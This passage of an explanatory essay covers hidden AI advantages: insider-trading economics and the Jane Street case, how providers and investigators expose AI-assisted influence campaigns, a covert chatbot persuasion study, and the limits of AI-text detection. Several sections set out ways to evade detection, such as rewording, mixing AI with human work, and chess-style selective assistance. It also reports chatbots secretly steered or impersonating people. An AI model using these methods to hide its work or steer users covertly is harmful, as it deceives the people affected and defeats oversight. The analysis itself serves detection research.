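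Jane Street argued that the market was too opaque for outsiders to have worked out its method from its trading. It also argued that a big competitor arriving with the same method "could not go unnoticed". It cited a 50 per cent fall in profits as evidence, according to Bloomberg News' *Millennium Slams Jane Street ‘Gamesmanship’ in Secrets Case* (2024). That happens to be close to what the first trader in the table above loses to one equal rival.

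The traders and Millennium denied using any secrets, and the other figures fit Jane Street's account less well. In Bloomberg News' *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024), one of the traders put the pair's earnings at Millennium at about $4 million, while Jane Street claimed to have lost more than $150 million. That gap doesn't match the model, in which a rival gains most of what the first trader loses. The defence later said Jane Street's India options team posted record results in the months after the two men left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024). The companies settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on who was right.

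Jane Street's lawsuit exposed more about the strategy than the departures had. The firm had blacked out the description of the strategy in its complaint, but a hearing on 19 April accidentally revealed that it involved options in India and had made $1 billion. India's market regulator, SEBI, began examining the firm's trading that month because of press reports, according to its order of 3 July 2025, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). SEBI might have discovered the trading anyway, because in December 2024 its staff noticed that a few firms were taking by far the largest risks on days when options expired. It first identified Jane Street's Indian entities from the email domain on their account forms.

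SEBI accused Jane Street of manipulation, which is different from knowing more than others. On one day in January 2024, options on an index of bank shares had 353 times the turnover of the shares. More than 1.6 million people and firms traded those options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares in the index. SEBI alleged that Jane Street moved prices in the share market, where it lost money, to profit in the much larger options market. If so, the firm was exploiting its own price impact, whereas Kyle's insider tries to limit hers.

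Jane Street made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years, and SEBI called about $570 million of that unlawful, Fortune (2025) reported. SEBI barred the firm from the market until it paid the disputed amount into escrow. Jane Street denies manipulation and told the appeal tribunal that earlier surveillance had found no evidence of it, according to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026). Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the two sides were still arguing over which trading records the firm could see, and SEBI said the matter was still under investigation.

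SEBI used Jane Street's profits to choose which days to examine, but said in its order that profits by themselves were no sign of illegality.

### AI traders

A trader who works out a share's value from public information can legally profit from it in the United States, however good her model is. A trader using an AI forecaster therefore runs less risk of prosecution than an employee trading on a tip, but more risk of being imitated. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* that a language model could predict share returns from news headlines, but that the profits fell as more people adopted such models.

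AI traders may also learn not to compete hard with each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put several simple learning programs, all with private information, into a market based on Kyle's model. Although the programs could not communicate, they learned to trade cautiously, earned more than they should have under competition, and left prices less informative. In quiet markets, each program held back because heavy trading by one visibly moved the price and set off heavy trading by the rest. In noisy markets, they held back because they had learned from a few unlucky losses to avoid large orders.

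The simulations used programs far simpler than current AI agents. If the result carries over to real markets, the table of rivals above overstates how quickly competing AI systems would use up a shared advantage, and regulators would find no messages between the firms to prove an agreement.

### Bets that exposed insiders

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens. Many of these markets are small, which makes it hard for an insider to hide. Kyle's formula, which is only approximate for a yes-or-no event, gives an insider an average profit of about $250 on a contract with even odds and noise of 1,000 contracts. An insider who wants much more than that has to place bets that stand out.

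In December 2025, an account on Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, made about $1 million by getting 22 of 23 bets right on Google's annual list of top searches. It had earlier won money betting on the release date of a Google Gemini model. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so other users could look up the account's history, and many concluded that its owner worked at Google.

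Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. The data company Unusual Whales had found 13 new accounts that together bet about $309,000 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI released its web browser. No public evidence connects those accounts to the employee. Splitting a large bet among new accounts makes each bet smaller, but several new accounts making the same correct bet within two days is itself unusual.

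The rival market Kalshi investigates small bets too. *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) describes its scrutiny of a handful of them. Kalshi's chief executive argues in *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) that transparent trading helps to expose insiders. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the public can't count the insiders who weren't caught. But prosecutors have begun to pay attention, and *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) covers a case against an employee of a large accounting firm.

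Someone who bets on inside information often exposes a secret that belongs to somebody else. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes this problem for armed forces. AI developers have it too. If managers decide to keep a new model secret until the spring, one employee betting a few thousand dollars can move the odds on its release in an afternoon.

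### What limits the size of a hidden edge?

In Kyle's one-round model, the insider's average profit is ½σu√Σ₀, where σu is the standard deviation of noise traders' total order and Σ₀ is the variance of the asset's value given public information. All of this profit comes from noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. A better AI system can give its owner more private information, but it can't add noise traders to the market. An owner who wants to earn a lot without attracting attention needs a market full of noise traders, as the Indian options market was.

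Noise traders may not stay in the market. SEBI found that 93 per cent of individuals who traded Indian share derivatives in the three years to March 2024 lost money. In October 2024, while it was still examining Jane Street, it announced measures against excessive trading in index options on expiry days. The losses were reason enough to act, regardless of who was on the other side of the trades. If noise traders leave or regulators restrict them, the insider's orders make up a larger share of the remaining trading and each one moves the price further.

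The owner can also spread small trades across many shares. An insider who makes $5,000 a round in one share could make $5 million a round in 1,000 unrelated shares without placing larger orders. The Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, has come closest to this. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), it earned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, although one of its leaders said that it was right on only slightly more than half of its trades. Investors have known for decades that the fund has an extraordinary advantage, but its main methods are still secret. Even so, Renaissance kept the fund at around $10 billion and paid out the profits, because larger trades would have moved prices too far against it.

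## How are covert influence campaigns that use AI found out?

A covert influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or decisions while hiding who is behind it. A trader can profit from orders that nobody notices, but its operators need the public to see their articles and posts. They try instead to hide that one group produced them all and who that group works for.

### Three views of one campaign

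A model provider can see its customers' prompts, the replies and the account details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence cases that involved its model Claude. The company often sees a campaign while the operators are still choosing targets and drafting material, but loses sight of it once they publish.

A social platform such as X or Facebook has records of the accounts that publish the material, including when each one opened, where its user logs in from and which other accounts share its posts. The platform can use these records to detect hundreds of accounts acting together without having to judge whether AI wrote their posts.

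Outside investigators, such as journalists, academics and campaign groups, start with publicly available text. They can also check whether a supposed expert exists, look up a website's registration and obtain leaked documents.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a network of news websites showed several signs of coordination. On 11 September 2025, apparently unconnected sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The network had about 70 such sites, each with invented journalists and a matching X account. At least 250 other X accounts commented on the stories, and most of these fake accounts were created in June and July 2025.

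The websites shared hosting, which let investigators connect them to a single operator. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Claude's records also showed that the operators had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which no reader could have known. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but they drew little response. Anthropic could not establish which clients had paid for them.

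Other cases began with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence networks, alerted Anthropic to activity in the Central African Republic. Anthropic then found a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, who was using Claude to write material for a radio station that the Russian mercenary group Wagner had founded in 2017. The broadcasts sounded like local journalism. Anthropic also found employment contracts in Claude's records that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and a scoring system for deciding which staff to dismiss.

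According to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, All Eyes on Wagner found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions connected to a coordinator in the Central African Republic. He worked for Politology, a Russian network that grew out of Wagner's political work and that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over.

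### Caught by their own paperwork

OpenAI published its first group of influence cases in May 2024. The five operations came from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and mostly used AI to write posts and comments. A firm called Stoic ran the Israeli operation and also used AI to invent authors for its posts and comments. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reports that Facebook's owner, Meta, also banned Stoic. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said AI had helped these operators produce and translate more material but hadn't solved their main problem of getting it in front of people in a believable way.

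Later operators also used chatbots for office work, which exposed them more thoroughly than their propaganda did. In 2025 OpenAI described "Sneer Review", a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write hostile comments about a video game and then an article claiming that the game had provoked a widespread backlash. Its operators also had ChatGPT write a performance review of how they had set up and run the campaign (KPBS, 2025). OpenAI's investigators found that the accounts' behaviour on social media closely matched the review.

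OpenAI described a similar case in February 2026. A user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. But Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which described a much larger effort against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also draws on work reports, which showed how a Chinese network had organised a campaign against American data centres.

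A campaign's paperwork often shows who is in charge, the budget and the purpose. Investigators who have only the posts must infer who ordered them. One operator in Bangladesh, who produced false stories in support of a political party, noted that "no one knows the news is fake". But operators exaggerate to their superiors and clients, so investigators have to check what they report. A Turkish company that sold an election-manipulation service in Malaysia had a dashboard for its fake accounts that counted views in the millions, and Anthropic could not verify the figures.

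Sometimes the AI-written material is only the first clue. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The institute's website listed famous scholars and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. OpenAI's staff checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One article, about migration, was attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

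The operators had told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian, but they took less care with the website, whose articles ChatGPT had not written. One article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and several related languages. The operation's AI-written posts were better disguised, but they led investigators to the institution they advertised.

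### A service with a hundred personas

In 2025 Anthropic exposed a business that sold political influence. According to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*, the business ran more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X, which interacted with thousands of real accounts. The personas promoted or attacked European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests, depending on the client.

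Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* describes a campaign whose operators wanted lasting relationships more than viral posts. The personas used jokes and sarcasm when somebody accused them of being bots. A structured record of each persona's activity and political views kept it in character across platforms and languages. Other Facebook users saw each persona as a separate stranger, but Anthropic could see the central system that kept them consistent, and it identified at least four campaigns within the operators' business.

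In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI used Anthropic's publication to link the business to "A2Z", an operation that OpenAI had exposed earlier. The same report found that operators increasingly use several companies' models, so each provider may see only part of a campaign. Banned customers can also return. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned a year after OpenAI first exposed it and made its videos with other companies' tools. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing leads. For example, a tip from OpenAI about a returning user led Anthropic to an operator in Kenya.

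### How far did the content travel?

Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale in 2020, before he joined OpenAI, to compare the impact of influence operations. It has six categories.

| Category | How far the content spread | Example | Accounts and output | How investigators found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Pro-government posts in Kenya | One operator; batches of exactly 50 tweets | Tip from OpenAI to Anthropic |
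| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | Election service in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts; a fake news site | Anthropic's monitoring of Claude |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | False stories in Bangladesh | 29 Claude accounts; at least 1,500 headlines | Anthropic's monitoring of Claude |
| 4 | Established media | Radio in the Central African Republic | One Claude account; daily news and scripts | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner |
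| 5 | Public figures respond to it or repeat it | "Dark Clark" in Latin America | A front research centre; forged documents and audio | OpenAI's investigation of ChatGPT accounts |
| 6 | A change of policy, violence or other concrete action | None of the cases here | | |

None of the five operations from May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Later scores are higher, but assigning them takes some judgement. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos.

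The scale measures how far content travels, not whether it changes minds. A campaign that won over 50,000 voters in one Facebook group would score 1, while a hoax that everyone disbelieved could score 5 if a minister denounced it. DiResta (2026) similarly writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can improve the quantity and quality of propaganda without necessarily influencing public opinion. High-scoring campaigns also tend to be ones that outsiders can find, because a denial or a fact-check is itself public evidence.

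### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian operation that the company called Dark Clark and an Iranian one that it called Bogus Bylines. Both used false identities to place material with people who had real audiences.

The Dark Clark campaign took its name from Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Its Russian operators hired local researchers under her name, paid them and directed their work. The researchers apparently did not know who employed them. An outsider who checked the staff would have found real people doing real research. They produced most of the centre's content, and OpenAI found more than 60 articles.

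The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and some of these discussed wages, hiring and dismissals. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded from these details that the group probably controlled the centre and was not just watching it or working for it.

The centre was only part of the campaign, which aimed mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators spread forged audio of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released another forged recording, in which an employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

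Dark Clark's most successful hoax began in Peru. Its operators posed as education officials and told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet covered one such event. After a Polish report on it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). This helped make Dark Clark the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category 5.

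OpenAI had to separate such results from false claims, because the operators also took credit for events they did not cause. Some of their claims overlapped with activities that investigators had already linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. The operators also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. But OpenAI could not establish that the same organisation was behind both the operators' work and the activities linked to Politology.

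Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT more for the propaganda itself. Its operators invented seven journalists, polished long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and pitched them to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also wrote batches of comments in English and Persian, which got few likes or replies.

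OpenAI put the Iranian operation in Category 4 and thought it looked like the work of a commercial firm, but could not identify the firm. The operation's invented journalists published articles for about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026. Middle East Monitor, a British website, ran at least 21 articles by four of them. Its editors were well placed to ask who these writers were, but the website took down their author pages only after the operation became public.

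Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies online influence, told NPR that AI had let the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. The Russians used AI mostly to save work, and it helped get them caught.

### The price of arguing quietly

These operators hid behind other people's products and platforms. The owner of a popular chatbot could simply instruct it to favour one side. The owner would be less likely to be caught if the chatbot argued gently and rarely, but would also persuade fewer people.

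Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured this loss in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited American voters to use a chatbot they had built, and after four weeks randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The other groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of these users had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

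That one open conversation changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument changed it by 1 point, with a margin of error that included zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the covert effect of 0.034.

Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the topic, even though the researchers added features to steer people towards economics. Among users who received a covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068, twice the overall figure but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short. In a typical conversation that mentioned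 basic income, the chatbot spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Even with this restraint, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to have ten conversations a week.

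The comparison overstates how well open persuasion would work in practice, because the researchers assigned people to the open conversation. If only one user in 20 agreed to such a conversation, a company would move its users by about 1 point on average, no more than covert argument did. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That result makes the conversation itself look more persuasive, but a company would still need people to take part.

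A one-point shift could also matter in a close vote. If half of a country's voters used the chatbot and it raised their support for one side by a point, that side's total share would rise by half a point.

In an experiment that began in November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as ordinary users, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In some replies, the AI tailored its argument to personal details it had inferred from the other user's earlier posts. The researchers reported in a draft that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

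The forum's users had not agreed to take part in the experiment and did not discover it themselves. The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after they had finished, and the moderators told the users the following month. Reddit said it had detected many of the fake accounts, but it had not known about the study. It threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish, so other scientists have had little chance to test the result.

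The Zurich accounts hid who was arguing, but they argued openly, on a forum whose users had come for an argument. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to hide that it was arguing at all. Most covert influence operations are more like the Zurich experiment, because a fake journalist can argue as forcefully as a real one. The 1-point result is therefore more reassuring about secretly biased chatbots than about fake experts.

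### What if the operator owns the model?

The published cases may understate how many people AI-assisted influence campaigns reach, because campaigns that go undetected have longer to grow. Anthropic found that most of the content it discovered drew little or no real engagement, but this was partly because it had stopped several campaigns before they could build an audience.

Investigators could estimate how many campaigns they miss by comparing independent lists. Suppose that model providers find 30 campaigns, outside investigators find 20, and six appear on both lists. The providers have then found six of the outsiders' 20, or 30 per cent. If they find the same share of all campaigns, there are about 100, and 56 are on neither list. But the two groups exchange tips, so the lists are not independent, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method would also miss any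 campaign that neither group had a chance of finding.

The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI has removed many of the repetitive patterns that exposed older networks of fake accounts. That is probably true of the wording, but it is harder for AI to give each account a separate history. LKM's commenting accounts were still opened within weeks of each other, and its websites still published at the same moment and shared hosting.

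A developer that used its own model for a covert campaign would avoid the scrutiny that exposed Dark Clark and the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025. Its employees might still notice the campaign in the company's records, but they would be investigating their own employer.

Leaks can be the main source of evidence about a covert campaign. GoLaxy, a Chinese company, appears to have used generative AI to build influence operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the evidence came from leaked internal documents. In a Lawfare podcast, researchers who had studied the documents described a system that collected millions of pieces of data a day, built psychological profiles and generated lasting personas.

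If the developer ran fake accounts on someone else's platform, the platform could still compare the accounts' logins and connections, when they were created and when they post. If the developer set up a front organisation, outsiders could trace the money, find copied work and interview the staff. These methods exposed influence operations before chatbots existed, and they don't depend on which model wrote the text. They work less well against a campaign that runs through private conversations, because outsiders can't read them.

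One of Anthropic's cases came close to this. Operators Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. Claude then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was run with AI. AI is most persuasive in open conversation, and an operator with its own model could hold such conversations with no provider to notice.

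Outsiders could more easily test whether a public chatbot was being steered, because they can talk to it themselves. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and its users noticed at once. Auditors could catch subtler steering by asking a chatbot the same questions every month. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) describes an audit in which NewsGuard, which rates news sources, asked Claude about pro-Kremlin falsehoods as a typical user might. Claude repeated them 15 per cent of the time, citing Russian state-affiliated media in every such case. In seven earlier audits it had cited such sources 4 per cent of the time.

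An audit like this can show that answers changed, but not why. Claude's answers could have shifted because of a new search tool or different training data, without anyone intending to favour Russia. Auditors also see only the answers their own accounts receive, so they could miss a bias aimed at particular users.

Some companies, such as Meta and Google, own both AI models and large social platforms where people would see the models' output. If one of them ran a covert campaign on its own platform, only employees, users and outside investigators would be left to expose it. According to Axios, the US government was already cutting back its work on exposing influence campaigns in 2025, so outside investigators there also have less official help.

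## Can AI-made work be disguised so that it does not reveal the system behind it?

Laundering means presenting AI-made work in a way that hides its origin or the strength of the system behind it. Influence campaigns do this with fake journalists. A company can also do it by putting an employee's name on a report, program or proof that its model produced.

An outsider who examines such work might ask whether AI made it, which model made it, or whether it shows a capability that nobody is known to have. Hiding one answer does not hide the others. Suppose the tunnel firm's model writes a report that estimates the cost of 20 tunnels to within 1 per cent, and an engineer rewrites it in his own words. The wording no longer points to AI, but the estimates are still better than any known method could produce. The firm could instead admit that AI wrote the report and let readers assume it was an ordinary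 chatbot. That would hide the model's strength until a rival gave the same surveys to an ordinary chatbot and got worse estimates.

### Judging one text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, tested four ways of recognising AI writing. A trained classifier learns from examples of human and AI text. A statistical test measures how predictable the words are to a language model. A model provider can also store everything its model writes and search those records for a match, or add a watermark, a pattern in word choice that readers don't notice.

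One common watermark uses the preceding word to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and makes the model favour green words. Anyone who knows how the lists are made can count the green words in a text. If half the vocabulary is green, a person writing 200 words will use about 100 green ones, give or take 7, so a text with 140 green words almost certainly carries the watermark. In a test on news articles, this method caught 99.8 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human ones.

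None of the four detection methods suits a private model. The classifier has no examples of the model's writing, the statistical test works best with access to the model itself, and the owner has no reason to share records or add a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues found that rewording AI text can greatly reduce detection by all four, often with little loss of quality.

They then worked out a limit on how good any detector could be. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and AI writing, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any set of texts. TV is 0 if people and the model write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text. For every detector,

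share of AI texts caught ≤ share of human texts wrongly flagged + TV.

If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts can catch at most 21 per cent of AI ones. To catch 90 per cent with the same rate of false alarms, it needs a TV of at least 0.89. Researchers often summarise a detector's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best possible detector satisfies

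AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

which is 0.68 when TV is 0.2.

The limit is proven, but the prediction that detection will get harder also requires TV to shrink as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found some evidence for this in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose larger versions produced text closer to human web text. However, OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to continue web text, while developers also train today's chatbots to be helpful. This gives the chatbots' writing distinctive patterns, so a stronger model does not necessarily write more like a person.

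### Adding up many items

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that observers often have more than one text, such as hundreds of posts from one social media account. If human and AI writing differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between a collection of one and a collection of the other approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow. Their theorem requires a number of texts proportional to 1/TV², so if a new model halves the distance to human writing, observers need about four times as many. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that a long text helps for the same reason as many short ones.

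Observers can add up evidence by taking the natural logarithm of the factor by which each item changes the odds, which gives a result in nats. Suppose each item from some source carries an average of 0.02 nats of evidence that AI made it. One item multiplies the odds by about 1.02, which nobody would notice. Multiplying the odds by 1,000 takes ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, which is about 345 items (6.91/0.02). That many items would move an observer from even odds to 1,000 to 1. An observer who began at 1,000 to 1 against, perhaps because she was watching a thousand authors, would need about 690 items to reach the same odds.

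This calculation assumes above all that the observer can link the items to one source. The tunnel firm's bids are easy to link because they carry its name. But 345 reports under 345 names look like the work of 345 people who might each have used a chatbot once, unless something such as a platform's login records connects them. The items must also be independent. If every report follows the same template, a quirk of the template counts as evidence only once. The observer also has to know how both people and the model write, which is difficult when the model is private.

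Even if all this holds, 345 is only an average. The total typically varies by about 3.7 nats in either direction by chance, so roughly one observer in six would still have odds below 25 to 1 after 345 items.

The owner can also mix AI-made items with human ones. If AI made a random half and the observer can't tell which half, each item provides only about a quarter as much evidence, because the strength of weak evidence falls with the square of the AI share. The observer then needs about 1,380 items, of which AI made 690. The owner can therefore release twice as much AI-made work before the observer reaches the same odds.

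### What large bodies of writing reveal

Observers who can't link texts to one author can still pool them and estimate what share had AI help. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues identified 379 style words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became markedly more common in biomedical abstracts in 2024. Studies that measured such jumps estimated that 12 to 16 per cent of that year's papers had AI help. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) found that those figures were far too low.

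They used the word "these" to illustrate the problem. On the trend from 2018 to 2022, it should have appeared in 33 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50 per cent. The earlier studies would have read the gap as 17 per cent AI use. But some abstracts with AI help would have contained the word anyway, and others don't contain it at all. If β is the share with AI help, q is the observed frequency of the word, and p is its frequency in human and in AI-assisted writing respectively, then

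q = (1 − β)p(human) + βp(AI).

Since p(AI) can't exceed 1, β must be at least (q − p(human))/(1 − p(human)), which is 0.17/0.67, or about 25 per cent. The researchers then looked for papers containing at least one word from a large set. Nearly every paper with AI help would contain one, so the minimum would be close to the true share. On this measure, 52 per cent of full papers showed signs of AI help in 2024 and 89 per cent in December 2025.

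The estimate depends on knowing how people would have written without AI, which gets harder every year. Some writers pick up the style of chatbots, while others avoid words that might make them sound like one. Surveys give some support to the high figure. In one from mid-2025, more than 70 per cent of researchers reported using AI to help with writing. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) gives a similar estimate, which rises from 42 per cent in 2025 to 72 per cent in 2026.

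In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated the share of AI text in other kinds of writing by finding the blend of known human and AI text that best matched each collection. When they tested the method on consumer complaints that contained no AI text, it gave an estimate of 1.8 per cent. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives main estimates of about 18 per cent for complaints about financial companies, 24 per cent for company press releases and 14 per cent for United Nations press releases. The method is sensitive to which models and prompts supply the AI text. Holzwarth and colleagues noted that two studies of the same computer science abstracts had estimated 18 and 35 per cent.

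AI writing has spread further since then. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that by August 2026 about one web page in four had text that AI had written or edited. But *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall, 2026) found that some words typical of AI writing became less common between 2024 and 2025, while others kept spreading. Some fields hardly show these words at all. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found practically no effect on the vocabulary of mathematics, where notation limits the choice of words.

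Most authors use AI, which helps the owner of a private AI advantage conceal it. Evidence that AI helped write a paper does not show that its author has access to a private system.

### A few good moves

Chess organisers have been looking for hidden machine help for much longer than editors. Engines, programs that play better than any person, are free, and a player who secretly consults one leaves a record of every move. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) describes Kenneth Regan's detection system, which the international chess federation uses. For each position, it estimates the chance that an honest player of a given strength would choose the move the engine ranks highest. If that chance is always 50 per cent, an honest player should match the engine in about 50 of 100 positions, with a standard deviation of 5. The system flags a player at around four standard deviations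 above the expected number, so the threshold in this example is about 70 matches. Over 1,600 positions, matching the engine 55 per cent of the time would be enough to be flagged.

A careful cheat asks for help only when it matters. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measured the gain by playing two weakened engines against each other and letting White take advice from a full-strength one. White scored about 0.51 points a game without help and 0.585 with advice on five random moves. Advice on one well-chosen move raised the score to 0.71, and advice on two raised it to 0.82.

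Turk and Polson simulated how often a test of their own would catch players who took help on their hardest moves.

| Assisted moves in each 40-move game | Chance of detection over 40 games |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

Two good moves a game therefore bring a large gain and are far too few for the test to detect. But the results would still look suspicious. Over 40 games with White against equal opponents, Keren's cheat would score about 33 points where an honest player would score about 20, a difference of nearly four standard deviations. Disguising the moves doesn't hide the score, though an honest player who was improving fast might score the same.

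Different tests catch different kinds of cheating. Turk and Polson also simulated players who made their best moves in the hardest positions but whose overall averages matched an honest player's. Regan's statistic could not distinguish them from honest players, while the new test, which considers the order of moves, caught 61 per cent of them over 40 games. The new test was much worse than a test of averages at catching players who took a little help on every move. Turk and Polson's growth formula uses the same arithmetic as the example of the 345 items. Against blatant cheating, each game added 0.313 nats of evidence on average, so reaching the threshold of 100 should take (ln 100)/0.313, or 14.7 games, and the simulated median was 14. All these players were simulated, and real ones may be less regular.

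Results alone can also lead to false accusations. In 2023, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik insinuated that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, had cheated to score 45.5 points in 46 online games. Chess.com ran nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. A later statistical analysis estimated a probability of about 99.6 per cent that he was innocent. A player who is much stronger than his opponents and plays thousands of games will have some remarkable runs.

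The tunnel firm could copy the careful chess cheat by using its model only where the model disagrees most with the firm's own estimators. Competitors would find this harder to detect than chess investigators do, because they can't run the firm's private model and compare its bids with the firm's, the way anyone can compare a chess engine's moves with a player's. They can compare the firm's bids only with what the tunnels eventually cost.

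### Which model was it?

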